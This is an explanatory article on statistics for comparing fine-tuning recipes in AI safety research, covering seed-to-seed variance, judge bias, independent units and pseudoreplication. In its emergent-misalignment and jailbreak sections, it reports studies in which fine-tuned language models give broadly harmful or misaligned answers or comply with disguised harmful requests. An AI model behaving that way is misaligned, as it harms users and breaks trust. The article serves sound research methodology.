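# Statistical pitfalls in comparing fine-tuning conditions for safety effects

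## What a comparison of fine-tuning conditions measures

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further, often on a few thousand examples of the desired behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, while a safety researcher might fine-tune the same model on bad medical advice to see what else changes. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests depends on the same weights, so it can change too.

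Researchers often fine-tune a model by freezing its original weights and training a small addition to them. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 32 has 262,144 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. In the standard set-up, A starts as random numbers and B as zeros, so the adapter initially has no effect. The training program also shuffles the examples. A single number, the training seed, determines both A's starting values and the order of the examples, so repeating the recipe with another seed produces a different model.

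A fine-tuning condition is a recipe of data, method and settings. Comparing a fine-tuned model with only the original can mislead, because fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data is harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on general question-and-answer data that contained no safety-related questions. In every case, the fine-tuned models complied with more unsafe requests than the originals. Fine-tuning one of the models on its own answers to the same questions did much less damage, so the content of the data seems to matter more than the mechanics of training. A study that compares a bad-advice model with only the original therefore measures the effect of the bad advice together with the loss of safety from ordinary fine-tuning. Separating the two requires another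 condition that uses harmless data and otherwise the same recipe.

To measure safety, researchers send each model a set of safety prompts. Some sets consist of plainly harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. Others consist of open questions or unfinished sentences that don't invite harm, and researchers check whether the model produces harmful content anyway. A judge, usually another language model in recent work, then labels each answer. The harmful-response rate is the share of answers that the judge labels harmful, misaligned or compliant with a harmful request.

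Many judges give a score, so that rate depends on the cut-off the researcher picks. It also depends on whether refusals count in the denominator. If a model refuses 500 of 1,000 requests and the judge finds 100 of the remaining answers harmful, the rate is 10% with refusals included and 20% without them. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, keep refusals where refusing is the safe thing to do and drop them where the judge has to check an answer against a known fact. Either rule is defensible as long as it is the same for every condition in the comparison.

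### Emergent misalignment

A widely studied test case is emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. As Domingues and colleagues recount, Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers at OpenAI then reported the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) for incorrect data in many other domains, and for reinforcement learning, where a model trains on rewards instead of example answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. They define a model as showing emergent misalignment if its version trained on insecure code scores significantly worse than its version trained on secure code, so the reliability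 of the finding depends on the statistics used to compare the two conditions.

### The levels of the data

The data from such a study have five levels: condition, training run, prompt, response and judge label. A training run is one execution of a recipe and yields one trained model. That model answers each prompt one or more times. Its answers to the same prompt differ because it normally picks each word at random from a list of likely ones. A sampling seed fixes those picks, and a setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. The judge then labels each response.

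Each run belongs to one condition, and each response belongs to one run and one prompt. Prompts are not nested within runs or conditions, because every run in every condition normally answers the same set. Researchers may also save a run's weights several times during training. Fraser and colleagues saved such a checkpoint after each of five passes through the training data. Checkpoints from one run show the same run at different times, so they do not count as separate runs.

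Published studies divide their effort among these levels very differently. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied which examples of bad career, car or education advice do the most harm. They removed selected examples, retrained the model and measured the change. They trained the model twelve times on each filtered dataset, once for each combination of four random adapter initializations and three shuffles of the data.

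| Study | Training runs per condition | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | 5 | 440 | 1 at each of two temperatures; 5 in some cases | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on human labels |
| Paulo and colleagues | 12 | 44 | 10 | Qwen 3 32B |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 2 | 240 | 3 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Domingues and colleagues | 1 | 3,202 | 10 for free-form prompts | GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B |

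The study with the most prompts has a single run per condition, and the one with the most runs has the fewest prompts. Both choices are defensible. Domingues and colleagues covered 8 models and 13 harmful datasets, and training every combination a dozen times would have required far more training. But the four designs support different claims, even where the number of judged answers is similar.

### An invented example

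The following study is invented, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. A researcher fine-tunes copies of one language model with the same method and settings, using harmless data in condition A and bad advice in condition B. Each condition has three training runs, each with its own seed, and each of the six resulting models answers the same 100 safety prompts 10 times. One judge labels all the answers.

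| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmless data) | 14% | 17% | 20% | 17% |
| B (bad advice) | 21% | 24% | 27% | 24% |

Each run contributes 1,000 answers, so each condition has 3,000. The judge labels 510 answers (17%) harmful in the harmless-data condition and 720 (24%) in the bad-advice condition, a difference of 7 percentage points. Runs of the same recipe differ by up to 6 points, and the safest bad-advice model is only 1 point worse than the least safe harmless-data model.

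### The parts of a score

Give each answer a score of 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 if not. For condition c, run r, prompt p and response k, the score is a sum of six parts:

$$Y_{crpk} = \mu_c + R_r + P_p + (CP)_{cp} + (RP)_{rp} + \varepsilon_{crpk}$$

- The condition mean, μ, is the harmful-response rate of the recipe, averaged over all the runs one might train with it and all the prompts one might ask.
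- The run effect, R, is how far one trained model lies above or below its recipe's mean. All 1,000 answers from that model share it.
- The prompt effect, P, is how much more or less harm a prompt draws out than the average prompt does, whatever the condition.
- The condition-by-prompt effect, CP, is the extra push that one recipe gives on one prompt. Bad career advice may do more damage on questions about money than on questions about history.
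- The run-by-prompt effect, RP, is a quirk of one trained model on one prompt, which other runs of the same recipe do not share.
- The response noise, ε, is what remains: the same model answers the same prompt harmfully on one attempt and harmlessly on the next.

Some made-up values show how the parts combine. Suppose the true mean of condition B is 24%, and its third run is 3 points above that. A prompt about making money quickly adds 15 points in any condition and another 8 under bad advice, but the third run's rate on this prompt is 2 points lower than these effects predict. The third run then answers the prompt harmfully with a probability of 24 + 3 + 15 + 8 − 2 = 48%. Each of its ten answers scores 0 or 1, and the difference between that score and 0.48 is response noise.

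All the parts except the condition mean vary randomly around zero, and each has its own variance, a measure of how widely it spreads. If these parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance within a condition. The square root of the variance of R is the between-run standard deviation, which is in percentage points.

Parts of this sum appear in earlier work on evaluating a single finished model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on a question as that question's mean plus a random part, and treats the questions as a sample from a much larger unseen pool. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between questions data noise and the variation between answers to one question prediction noise, and mentions training seeds as a further source. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts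 Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the fullest version, adding terms for the wording of the prompt, the temperature, the judge and several of their combinations. None of these formulas has a separate term for the training run. That is reasonable when choosing between two existing models, because the models are fixed, but a claim about a recipe also needs the terms R and RP.

The sum has no term for the judge because the invented study uses only one. The judge's random errors are part of the response noise. A judge that is uniformly strict raises both condition means and does little harm to the comparison. But a judge that marks responses as worse for a writing style that only condition B teaches would raise B's mean alone, and the increase would be indistinguishable from real harm in the scores. Messing examined 141 items from AILuminate, an industry safety benchmark, and found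 that the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, the judges' disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%, and the wording of the prompts for less than 0.5%.

A plain sum is also a simplification for scores of 0 and 1, because probabilities must stay between 0% and 100% and the noise is greatest for prompts with probabilities near 50%. Statisticians often handle this with a generalized linear mixed model, which has the same parts but adds the effects on a transformed scale and converts the result back into a probability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed such models for AI evaluation, in part because they separate variation between questions from variation within them.

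The comparison is meant to measure the difference between the two condition means, μ for B minus μ for A, which is estimated from the six trained models and the 100 prompts. A narrower question is whether these three bad-advice models did worse than these three harmless-data models on these prompts. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, makes a similar distinction for prompts, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, and warns that the two need different calculations. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set while the evidence about the wider universe is too weak to separate them. The same distinction applies to training runs. A company deciding which of six finished models to release may care only about those six, whereas a paper's claim that "bad advice makes models less safe" concerns the training recipe.

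### Standard errors, intervals, p-values and power

Any estimate of that difference would change somewhat if the researcher repeated the study, and a few terms describe the size of that change.

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. For a rate p calculated from n independent answers, Miller gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n). If a model answers 100 unrelated prompts once each and 20 answers are harmful, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

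A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 12% to 28%. The 95% is the share of such intervals that would contain the true value if researchers computed them in very many studies and every assumption behind them held.

The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed, if there were no true difference and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two trials that both find a difference of 3. With a standard error of 2 the p-value is 0.13, and with a standard error of 1 it is 0.003. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, only the second result counts as statistically significant, although both trials found the same difference.

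A false positive is a significant result when no true difference exists. With a significance threshold of 0.05, about 5 in 100 tests will produce a false positive when there is no true difference, if the test's assumptions hold. Power is the probability that a test will detect a true difference of a stated size. A study with 80% power would detect that difference in about 80 of 100 repetitions, and two independent studies with that power would both detect it 64% of the time.

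People often misread p-values and confidence intervals, and training does not reliably prevent it. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians and teachers of methodology, and found widespread errors in every group. A common error is to read a p-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance that there is no difference.

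When comparing fine-tuning conditions, the most important parts of these definitions are the assumptions. As Greenland and colleagues stress, a small p-value shows only that the data fit badly with the whole set of assumptions, not which ones failed. Miller's formula for the standard error assumes independent answers. In the invented study, however, the 1,000 answers from each trained model share its run effect, and each prompt has 60 answers. Does the 7-point difference rest on 6,000 observations, 100 prompts or six training runs? And can the researcher conclude that bad advice made the model less safe?

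## Measuring how far results move when only the random seed changes

To judge whether the 7-point difference in the invented study is evidence about bad advice, we need to know how much a harmful-response rate varies when only the training seed changes. Few studies have measured this for safety. Their results suggest a standard deviation between runs of very roughly 1 to 5 points, depending on the model, the recipe and the score.

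### What a training seed sets and what it leaves fixed

The training seed usually fixes the adapter's starting values, the order of the examples, and dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. The order matters because training corrects the weights in many small steps, each starting from the result of the previous one.

The random seed controls different things in different studies. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used no dropout and added no new weights, so their fine-tuning seed set only the order of the examples. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, Hoque and Hossain (2026) let the seed change the adapter's starting values, the order of the examples and the dropout, but deliberately kept the set of training examples fixed.

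Changing only the seed normally leaves the original model, the training settings and the dataset fixed. The dataset is the easiest to overlook. Many different sets of 5,000 examples would count as "bad medical advice", and running five seeds on one set measures the spread only for that set. If the claim is about bad medical advice in general, varying only the seed understates the uncertainty, so some runs should use newly collected or resampled data.

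### Why the same seed can give different models

Setting the seed does not make a run exactly repeatable. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many parallel threads and can combine their results in a different order each time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes this effect as a fundamental source of nondeterminism in deep learning.

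To measure how far these tiny differences grow, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model twice with the same seed. The two runs' losses matched for two steps and differed from the third, but the finished models still behaved much alike. In a check on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, repeating a run with the same seed changed the refusal rate by at most 1.6 points on any of seven prompt sets. Across three different seeds, the largest gap in refusal rate ranged from 2.8 to 7.6 points, depending on the prompt set.

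Same-seed repeats differed more in pretraining, the much longer first stage in which a model learns from general text. When the team repeated a full pretraining run with its original seed, the new weights ended up 94% as far from the original ones as the weights of a run with another seed, so the repeat was close to a fresh run. A same-seed repeat of a fine-tuning run is closer to a copy, at least in this set-up, and is therefore a poor measure of the spread between runs.

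Rounding also affects a finished model's answers to prompts. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word, outputs can differ between types of GPU, numbers of GPUs and batch sizes when the weights, prompts and software are the same. A researcher who tests condition A on one type of GPU and condition B on another adds a difference between the conditions that the random seed doesn't control.

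### Five seeds per recipe

In June 2025, Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada published one of the most direct measurements of variation between seeds. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless general-instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, each cut to 14,624 examples. They trained each of the four model-dataset combinations with five seeds for five epochs, or passes through the data, and saved a checkpoint after each epoch, which gave 100 checkpoints. They tested each checkpoint on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7. The harmfulness score is the share of requests on which the model gave substantial help.

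Testing at two temperatures helps separate the randomness of training from the randomness of sampling answers. At temperature 0, the five runs of a recipe differ because of the training seed, apart from any rounding effects. At 0.7, sampling adds further variation. To measure the effect of sampling alone, the team also ran the benchmark five times on single models at 0.7. Fine-tuned models generally varied more between evaluations than the originals did, and the variation was large enough that chance in a single evaluation could change a researcher's conclusion.

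The most extreme case was the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. Fraser and colleagues attribute the gap to the seed, but they describe it right after explaining that the two kinds of randomness compound at temperature 0.7, so it probably includes some noise from sampling the answers.

Even so, fine-tuning raised harmfulness above the original model's in every open-model case. The spread is a bigger problem when the differences between conditions are smaller. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges of the five runs overlapped so much that a researcher with a single run might have concluded otherwise.

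"Every case" refers to two small models and two similar datasets. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own interface, the model became safer on average, probably because OpenAI applies safety measures during or after fine-tuning. A follow-up from the same institute, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), also reported more mixed results, from fine-tuning four open models on five harmless datasets. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, and only the smallest model ended with an average increase.

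The follow-up varied the size and placement of the LoRA adapters instead of the seed, so its error bands show sensitivity to those settings and do not estimate the between-run standard deviation. It also shows how spread can be an artefact of the judge. After training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, the harmfulness scores of the two Qwen models in the study fluctuated wildly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models often answered safety questions with a single character or word, and that the judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Reading a few answers from the runs with the most different scores is a quick way to catch this problem.

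### From a range to a standard deviation

Papers often report only the lowest and highest scores from several runs. If the scores are normally distributed, the range averages 1.69 standard deviations for three runs, 2.06 for four, and 2.33 for five. Dividing Fraser and colleagues' 9-point range by 2.33 gives an estimated standard deviation of about 3.9 points, or 0.04.

This is the total spread, including the response noise. Because the variances of independent parts add up, the between-run part is

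$$s_{\text{between}} = \sqrt{s_{\text{total}}^2 - s_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

With 440 requests, one answer each and a rate of about 77.5%, the response noise is at most √(0.775 × 0.225/440), or 2.0 points. The actual noise is lower because the formula assumes that every request has the same chance of a harmful answer. In practice, a model nearly always complies with some requests and nearly always refuses others, so its answers to those hardly vary. Subtracting the variance from the full 2.0 points of noise leaves a standard deviation of √(3.9² − 2.0²) ≈ 3.3 points. The between-run standard deviation is therefore about 3.3 to 3.9 points.

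That estimate is probably too high for a typical case, because Fraser and colleagues picked this case as the most extreme. Four combinations of model and data, five epochs and two temperatures make 40 sets of five runs. If all 40 sets were independent and had the same true standard deviation, the widest range would typically exceed 4 standard deviations, so a range of 9 points would imply a total standard deviation of about 2 points. But the sets are not independent, since checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, and the true standard deviation may well differ between models. The typical total standard deviation is probably between 2 and 4 points.

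The spread between seeds also depends on what the researcher measures. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for three ways of training the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. Across the matched checkpoints, the largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests, but 8.0 points for refusals of harmless requests that merely look dangerous. This may be partly because rates near zero have little room to vary. The standard deviation of one safety score is therefore a poor guide to that of another, even for the same models.

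### How much of the variance comes from each stage of training

All five of Fraser and colleagues' runs for a given recipe start from the same original model, which came from a single pretraining run that could have turned out differently. In October 2026, Chang and colleagues separated the randomness of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. They took 75 one-billion-parameter base models that other researchers had released, covering 25 pretraining data recipes (each a different collection of text) with three pretraining seeds per recipe. Using two seeds for each base model, they then applied the same post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant that refuses harmful requests), which produced 150 models.

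Each model generated 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. A judge model, WildGuard, classified each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. A model's vulnerability on a prompt is the share of its answers that were non-refusals, and its mean vulnerability is the average over all prompts.

| Source of variation in mean vulnerability | Standard deviation | Share of variance | 95% interval for the share |
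|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data recipe | 3.5 points | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model (pretraining run) | 2.7 points | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 2.1 points | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The shares are corrected for the judge's errors, but the standard deviations use its raw labels. The intervals are wide, and the data do not show whether the base model or the post-training seed contributes more. Random variation in the answers adds only 0.15 points, because each model gave more than 64,000 of them. That many answers give an almost exact rate for one model, but they do not reduce the 2.1 points of variation between models that differ only in their post-training seed.

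One model per data recipe is weak evidence about the recipe. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using a single model from each, the recipes ranked in the opposite order from their six-model averages 23.4% of the time. As an estimate of its recipe's mean, a single model's score has a standard error of 3.44 points, nearly the same as the 3.5-point standard deviation among recipes.

In a typical fine-tuning comparison, all conditions start from the same base model, so runs of the same condition differ only in the fine-tuning seed. The 2.1 points are the relevant figure for a claim about that base model. Showing that bad advice makes language models in general less safe requires testing several base models, no matter how many fine-tuning seeds are run on one.

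Human labels showed that WildGuard, the judge behind these figures, had counted many refusals as compliance. Correcting for this cuts every model's rate by about half, lowering average vulnerability from 52.8% to 27.8%, and would shrink the standard deviations by about half too. With another judge, Qwen3Guard, the data recipe's share of the variance falls to 23%, while the base model accounts for 49% and the post-training seed for 28%. The models are small, and their post-training used more than 800,000 examples followed by a second stage on preferences between answers. A short LoRA run on a few thousand examples of bad advice could be more or less sensitive to its seed.

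### How often a model fails and where it fails

Chang and colleagues also asked whether two models fail on the same prompts. For each pair, they computed the correlation between the two models' lists of 3,212 vulnerabilities, after removing the effect of sampling noise. A correlation of 1 means the two lists rise and fall together perfectly.

| The two models differ in | Average correlation |
|---|---|
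| Post-training seed only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and data recipe | 0.779 |

A new post-training seed barely changes the pattern of failures across prompts, even though it accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the average failure rate. The patterns are compared by correlation, which ignores any shift that affects all prompts equally. For example, if one model's failure rates on three prompts are 10%, 40% and 70%, and another's are 14%, 44% and 74%, the correlation is exactly 1, even though the second model fails 4 points more often. In the models tested, a new post-training seed mainly changes how often a model fails, while a new pretraining run also changes which prompts it fails on most.

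If this result carries over to other kinds of fine-tuning, the weak spots found in one run are likely to recur in other runs from the same base model. The overall harmful-response rate is less repeatable. A shift in the rate is also harder to notice, because it moves most prompts in the same direction, just as a treatment effect would.

### Benchmark scores, cognitive biases and a vanishing trend

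Before today's chat models, studies from 2020 and 2021 found that the results of fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, were very sensitive to the random seed. A 2022 survey of 85 language-processing papers found that 24 used a single fixed seed.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. The standard deviation of the score, which they label "variance", ranged from 0.07 points on one task to 18.22 on another. The task with the larger spread is a yes/no problem with an average accuracy of about 70%, so some runs may have failed to learn it. Three runs at 85% and two at 47% would produce almost exactly these figures. A standard deviation describes such a split poorly, which is a good reason to list every run's result.

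Zhou and colleagues also compared individual predictions. On a task about word meanings, the accuracy of the five runs had a standard deviation of only 2.8 points, but pairs of runs agreed on just 79% of the questions on average. So Chang and colleagues' finding that a new fine-tuning seed barely changes where a model fails may not hold for other models and tasks.

Behavioural scores can change with the random seed even when a general benchmark score barely moves. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two open models with three seeds per recipe and measured 32 cognitive biases, including negativity bias, the tendency to give too much weight to negative information. Each bias score runs from −1 to 1. For one recipe, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 45%, 46% and 45% with the three seeds, while the negativity bias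 score was −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10. Most biases moved far less, and Itzhak and colleagues call the overall variation moderate.

Even within one study, the seed can account for most of the variance in one measure but not in another. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, attributes 85.3% of the variance in a measure of ethnic disparity to the training seed and only 8.3% to compression level. For gender and age disparity, compression level accounts for 87.5% and 90.8% of the variance.

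Hoque and Hossain's study illustrates how a seed can create a false finding. They fine-tuned a model to pick the one true statement about an image from a set of three. With seed 42, the error rate fell from 4.9% with 2,000 training examples to 3.5% with 2,600, which looked like a benefit of more data. They then retrained the model at four dataset sizes with three new seeds.

| Training examples | Error with seed 42 | Mean error with three fresh seeds |
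|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9% | 3.97% |
| 2,348 | 3.9% | 4.03% |
| 2,600 | 3.5% | 4.07% |
| 3,000 | 4.0% | 4.07% |

The trend disappeared, although with seed 42 the improvement from 2,000 to 2,348 examples had been statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 2.0 points. That interval correctly measured the uncertainty from having only 1,000 test questions, but it didn't account for variation between training runs. Three seeds per size are too few to rule out a small benefit from more data, but the original curve is no longer evidence for one.

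### A pilot estimate of the between-run standard deviation

Published values give a rough idea of the spread to expect, but it varies so much between models and scores that each study should estimate its own. A small pilot can do this in six steps.

1. Write down the recipe, the safety score and the seeds before training anything. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning agents, fixed three pilot seeds and a rule for generating 27 more in a plan file. This prevents a researcher from quietly replacing a seed that gives an awkward result.
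2. Train three to five models per condition, changing the seed and nothing else. Include every condition if possible, because one recipe may be less stable than another.
3. Put the same prompts to every model several times, with the same judge, hardware and generation settings.
4. Calculate each run's harmful-response rate and the standard deviation of those rates, dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs minus one.
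5. Estimate the response noise from the repeated answers. If a model gives K answers to a prompt and a share q of them is harmful, the variance of that prompt's average is about q(1 − q)/(K − 1). Add this up over all P prompts, divide by P² to get the noise variance of the run's rate, and average the result over the runs.
6. Subtract the noise variance from the squared standard deviation of step 4 and take the square root. If the result of the subtraction is negative, report zero, as *Memory or a Clock?* does. A zero here means that the pilot could not detect a spread, not that there is none.

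Sampling new answers from one trained model measures only the noise in its responses. *SHARD* (2026), a safety-training paper, samples five answers per prompt from one fixed adapter because retraining every model was too expensive, and acknowledges that this is no substitute for several training seeds. Another common shortcut is to retrain only the new method with several seeds. *HARC* (2026) retrains its own safety method with three seeds and finds a small spread on Llama, but it uses a single run of each competing trained method, so its error bars capture training-seed variation only for its own method.

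In the invented study, the rates of each condition's three runs are spaced 3 points apart, so their standard deviation is 3 points in both conditions. With 1,000 answers per model, the response noise is at most about 1.2 points for the harmless data and 1.4 for the bad advice. Subtracting the variance of that noise leaves a between-run standard deviation of at least 2.7 points, so most of the spread comes from differences between the trained models, and more answers per model would hardly reduce it.

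But three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the true value when the observed value is 3 points, assuming the runs' rates follow a normal distribution.

| Training runs | 95% interval for a standard deviation of 3 points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 to 96 points |
| 3 | 1.6 to 18.9 points |
| 5 | 1.8 to 8.6 points |
| 10 | 2.1 to 5.5 points |
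| 30 | 2.4 to 4.0 points |

With two runs, the upper limit is too large to make sense for a rate that cannot exceed 100%, so two runs give almost no information about the size of the spread. They can still show that a result fails to repeat, and Schreiber and Goldstein used their two seeds for this purpose.

A pilot can easily make a recipe look more stable than it is. The observed standard deviation is less than half the true value 22% of the time with three runs and 9% with five. If three runs land within half a point of each other, luck is a likely explanation, especially when similar studies have found spreads of several points.

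If the conditions seem about equally variable, the researcher can pool them by averaging their variances. The two conditions of the invented study together then give the same precision as five runs of one recipe, with an interval of 1.8 to 8.6 points for the standard deviation. Narrowing the interval much further takes a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours to post-train each of their 150 models but less than 2 to generate and judge its answers, so a researcher with limited compute may be tempted to generate more answers instead of training more models. The number of runs needed to detect a given difference depends on the planned test, but a plan based only on the pilot's standard deviation of 3 points could be far too optimistic. It is safer to check how well the plan would work if the true standard deviation were 5 or even 8 points.

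## Deciding what counts as an independent sample

The invented study has 6,000 judged answers, 100 prompts and six training runs. Which of these numbers is the sample size depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. The same data could support three kinds of claim:

- A checkpoint claim compares two finished models: this one is less safe than that one.
- A recipe claim compares two ways of training: bad advice tends to produce less safe models than harmless data does.
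- An existence claim concerns what is possible: fine-tuning on bad advice can produce an unsafe model.

It is easy to measure a difference between two checkpoints and then write it up as a difference between two recipes.

### The unit for each claim

For a checkpoint claim, the two models are fixed, and the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers. Suppose the question is whether the third bad-advice model, at 27%, is less safe than the first harmless-data model, at 14%. Testing more prompts would help answer it, but training more models would not. The prompts are the independent units, because ten answers to one prompt largely repeat the same information. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace (2026)* follows this rule for most of its measurements, counting 195 rows of data as 75 prompt clusters and 670 judged answers as 52.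 One set of its tests counts all 195 rows instead, which according to the paper is about two and a half times as many observations as its own convention allows.

A claim about a recipe also covers models that nobody has trained yet. The six trained models are a sample of all the models the two recipes could produce, so the training run is the unit. *The MultiBERTs (2021)*, which accompanied a set of retrained copies of BERT, recommends comparing training procedures by their average behaviour over seeds. It estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on many random resamples of the data, and accounts for both the seeds and the test items.

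One well-measured run can show that an effect is possible. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the original emergent-misalignment experiment on GPT-4o, using its eight questions and about 800 answers per model. The judge rated 7.5% of the answers as misaligned after training on insecure code and 0.2% after training on secure code, or roughly 60 and 2 answers. Another seed might give 3% or 15%, but this run would still have produced a misaligned model. The main risk is measurement error, so the researcher should read the answers and try a second judge.

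Even a biased choice of prompts can support an existence claim. Betley and colleagues picked those eight questions after seeing which ones gave interesting results. Misaligned answers to them still show that a model can give such answers, but the rate is a poor guide to its behaviour in general. In the original study, the misalignment rate was 20% on the eight questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

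Safe results are much weaker evidence that something cannot happen. A recipe that goes wrong in half of its runs will still produce three safe models in a row one time in eight.

| Claim | Independent unit | What makes the evidence stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Model X is less safe than model Y | Prompt | More prompts |
| Recipe B tends to produce less safe models than recipe A | Training run | More runs of both recipes |
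| Recipe B can produce an unsafe model | One run is enough | Checking that the harmful answers are real |

A claim about language models in general also needs several base models.

### Training seeds and sampling seeds

"Three seeds" can mean three trained models or three rounds of answers from one model. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) compared coding agents with different sets of tools and ran every combination of task and tool set with three seeds. The study involved no training, so each seed was a new attempt at the same task by the same model.

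Yang and colleagues therefore use the task as the unit. They average the three attempts at each task, take the difference between two tool sets, and analyse 93 such differences on one benchmark and 100 on the other. This is the right unit for studying how the tools affect existing agents across tasks, as they do, but it would be wrong for studying a training recipe, however many attempts they made.

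A sample can be smaller than it looks even in a study that trains no models. *Amplify, Don't Create (2026)*, a paper on attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads, warns against reporting a sample size of 12 after running four models on three tasks. The four results on each task are correlated because they share the task's structure, so a claim about tasks has a sample size of three. The paper recommends that every study state its independent unit.

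*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a more extreme case, in which a researcher generates 1,000 answers with one model and analyses them as if they came from 1,000 people. Lin explains that if every answer starts from a fresh conversation with the same prompt and settings, the answers may be independent draws from that model's distribution. But they all come from a model with the same weights and training history, so they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are.

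The invented study has the same problem. Once the researcher knows that the third bad-advice model has a rate of 27%, its earlier answers to a prompt don't help predict the random part of its next one, so in that sense the answers are independent. But all 1,000 answers come from a model whose rate happens to be 3 percentage points above its recipe's average, and the researcher can't discover this by sampling more answers from that model.

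### Pseudo-replication

Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as testing for a treatment effect with an error term that does not fit the hypothesis. In one example, researchers want to know whether maple leaves decompose at different rates in 1 metre and 10 metres of water. They put eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, collect them after a month and run a significance test. A significant result is evidence that the two spots differ, but not that the depths do, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much.

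In a fine-tuning study, the answers correspond to the bags, the trained model to the spot, and the recipe to the depth. The experimental unit is the thing to which the researcher independently applies the treatment. A researcher who trains a model on bad advice applies that treatment once per training run, and the prompts and answers only measure the result. Eight bags at one spot measure that spot more precisely than one bag, just as 1,000 answers measure a model more precisely than 100.

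Hurlbert also calculated how badly this can mislead, using the example of a field with 52 beetles per square metre in one half and 50 in the other. Researchers spray one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, count the beetles in several sample squares in each half, and run a test at the 5% level. In a better design, they would randomly assign small plots across the field to the two treatments.

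| Samples or plots per treatment | False positives, one half-field per treatment | False positives, randomly assigned plots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 30 | 16% | 5% |
| 100 | 42% | 5% |
| 300 | 88% | 5% |

Taking more samples makes the researchers more certain that the two halves differ, which is true, but they wrongly attribute the difference to the herbicide. If they randomly assign plots, the false-positive rate stays at 5% regardless of how many plots they use. Hurlbert reviewed 176 ecological field experiments and found pseudo-replication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests.

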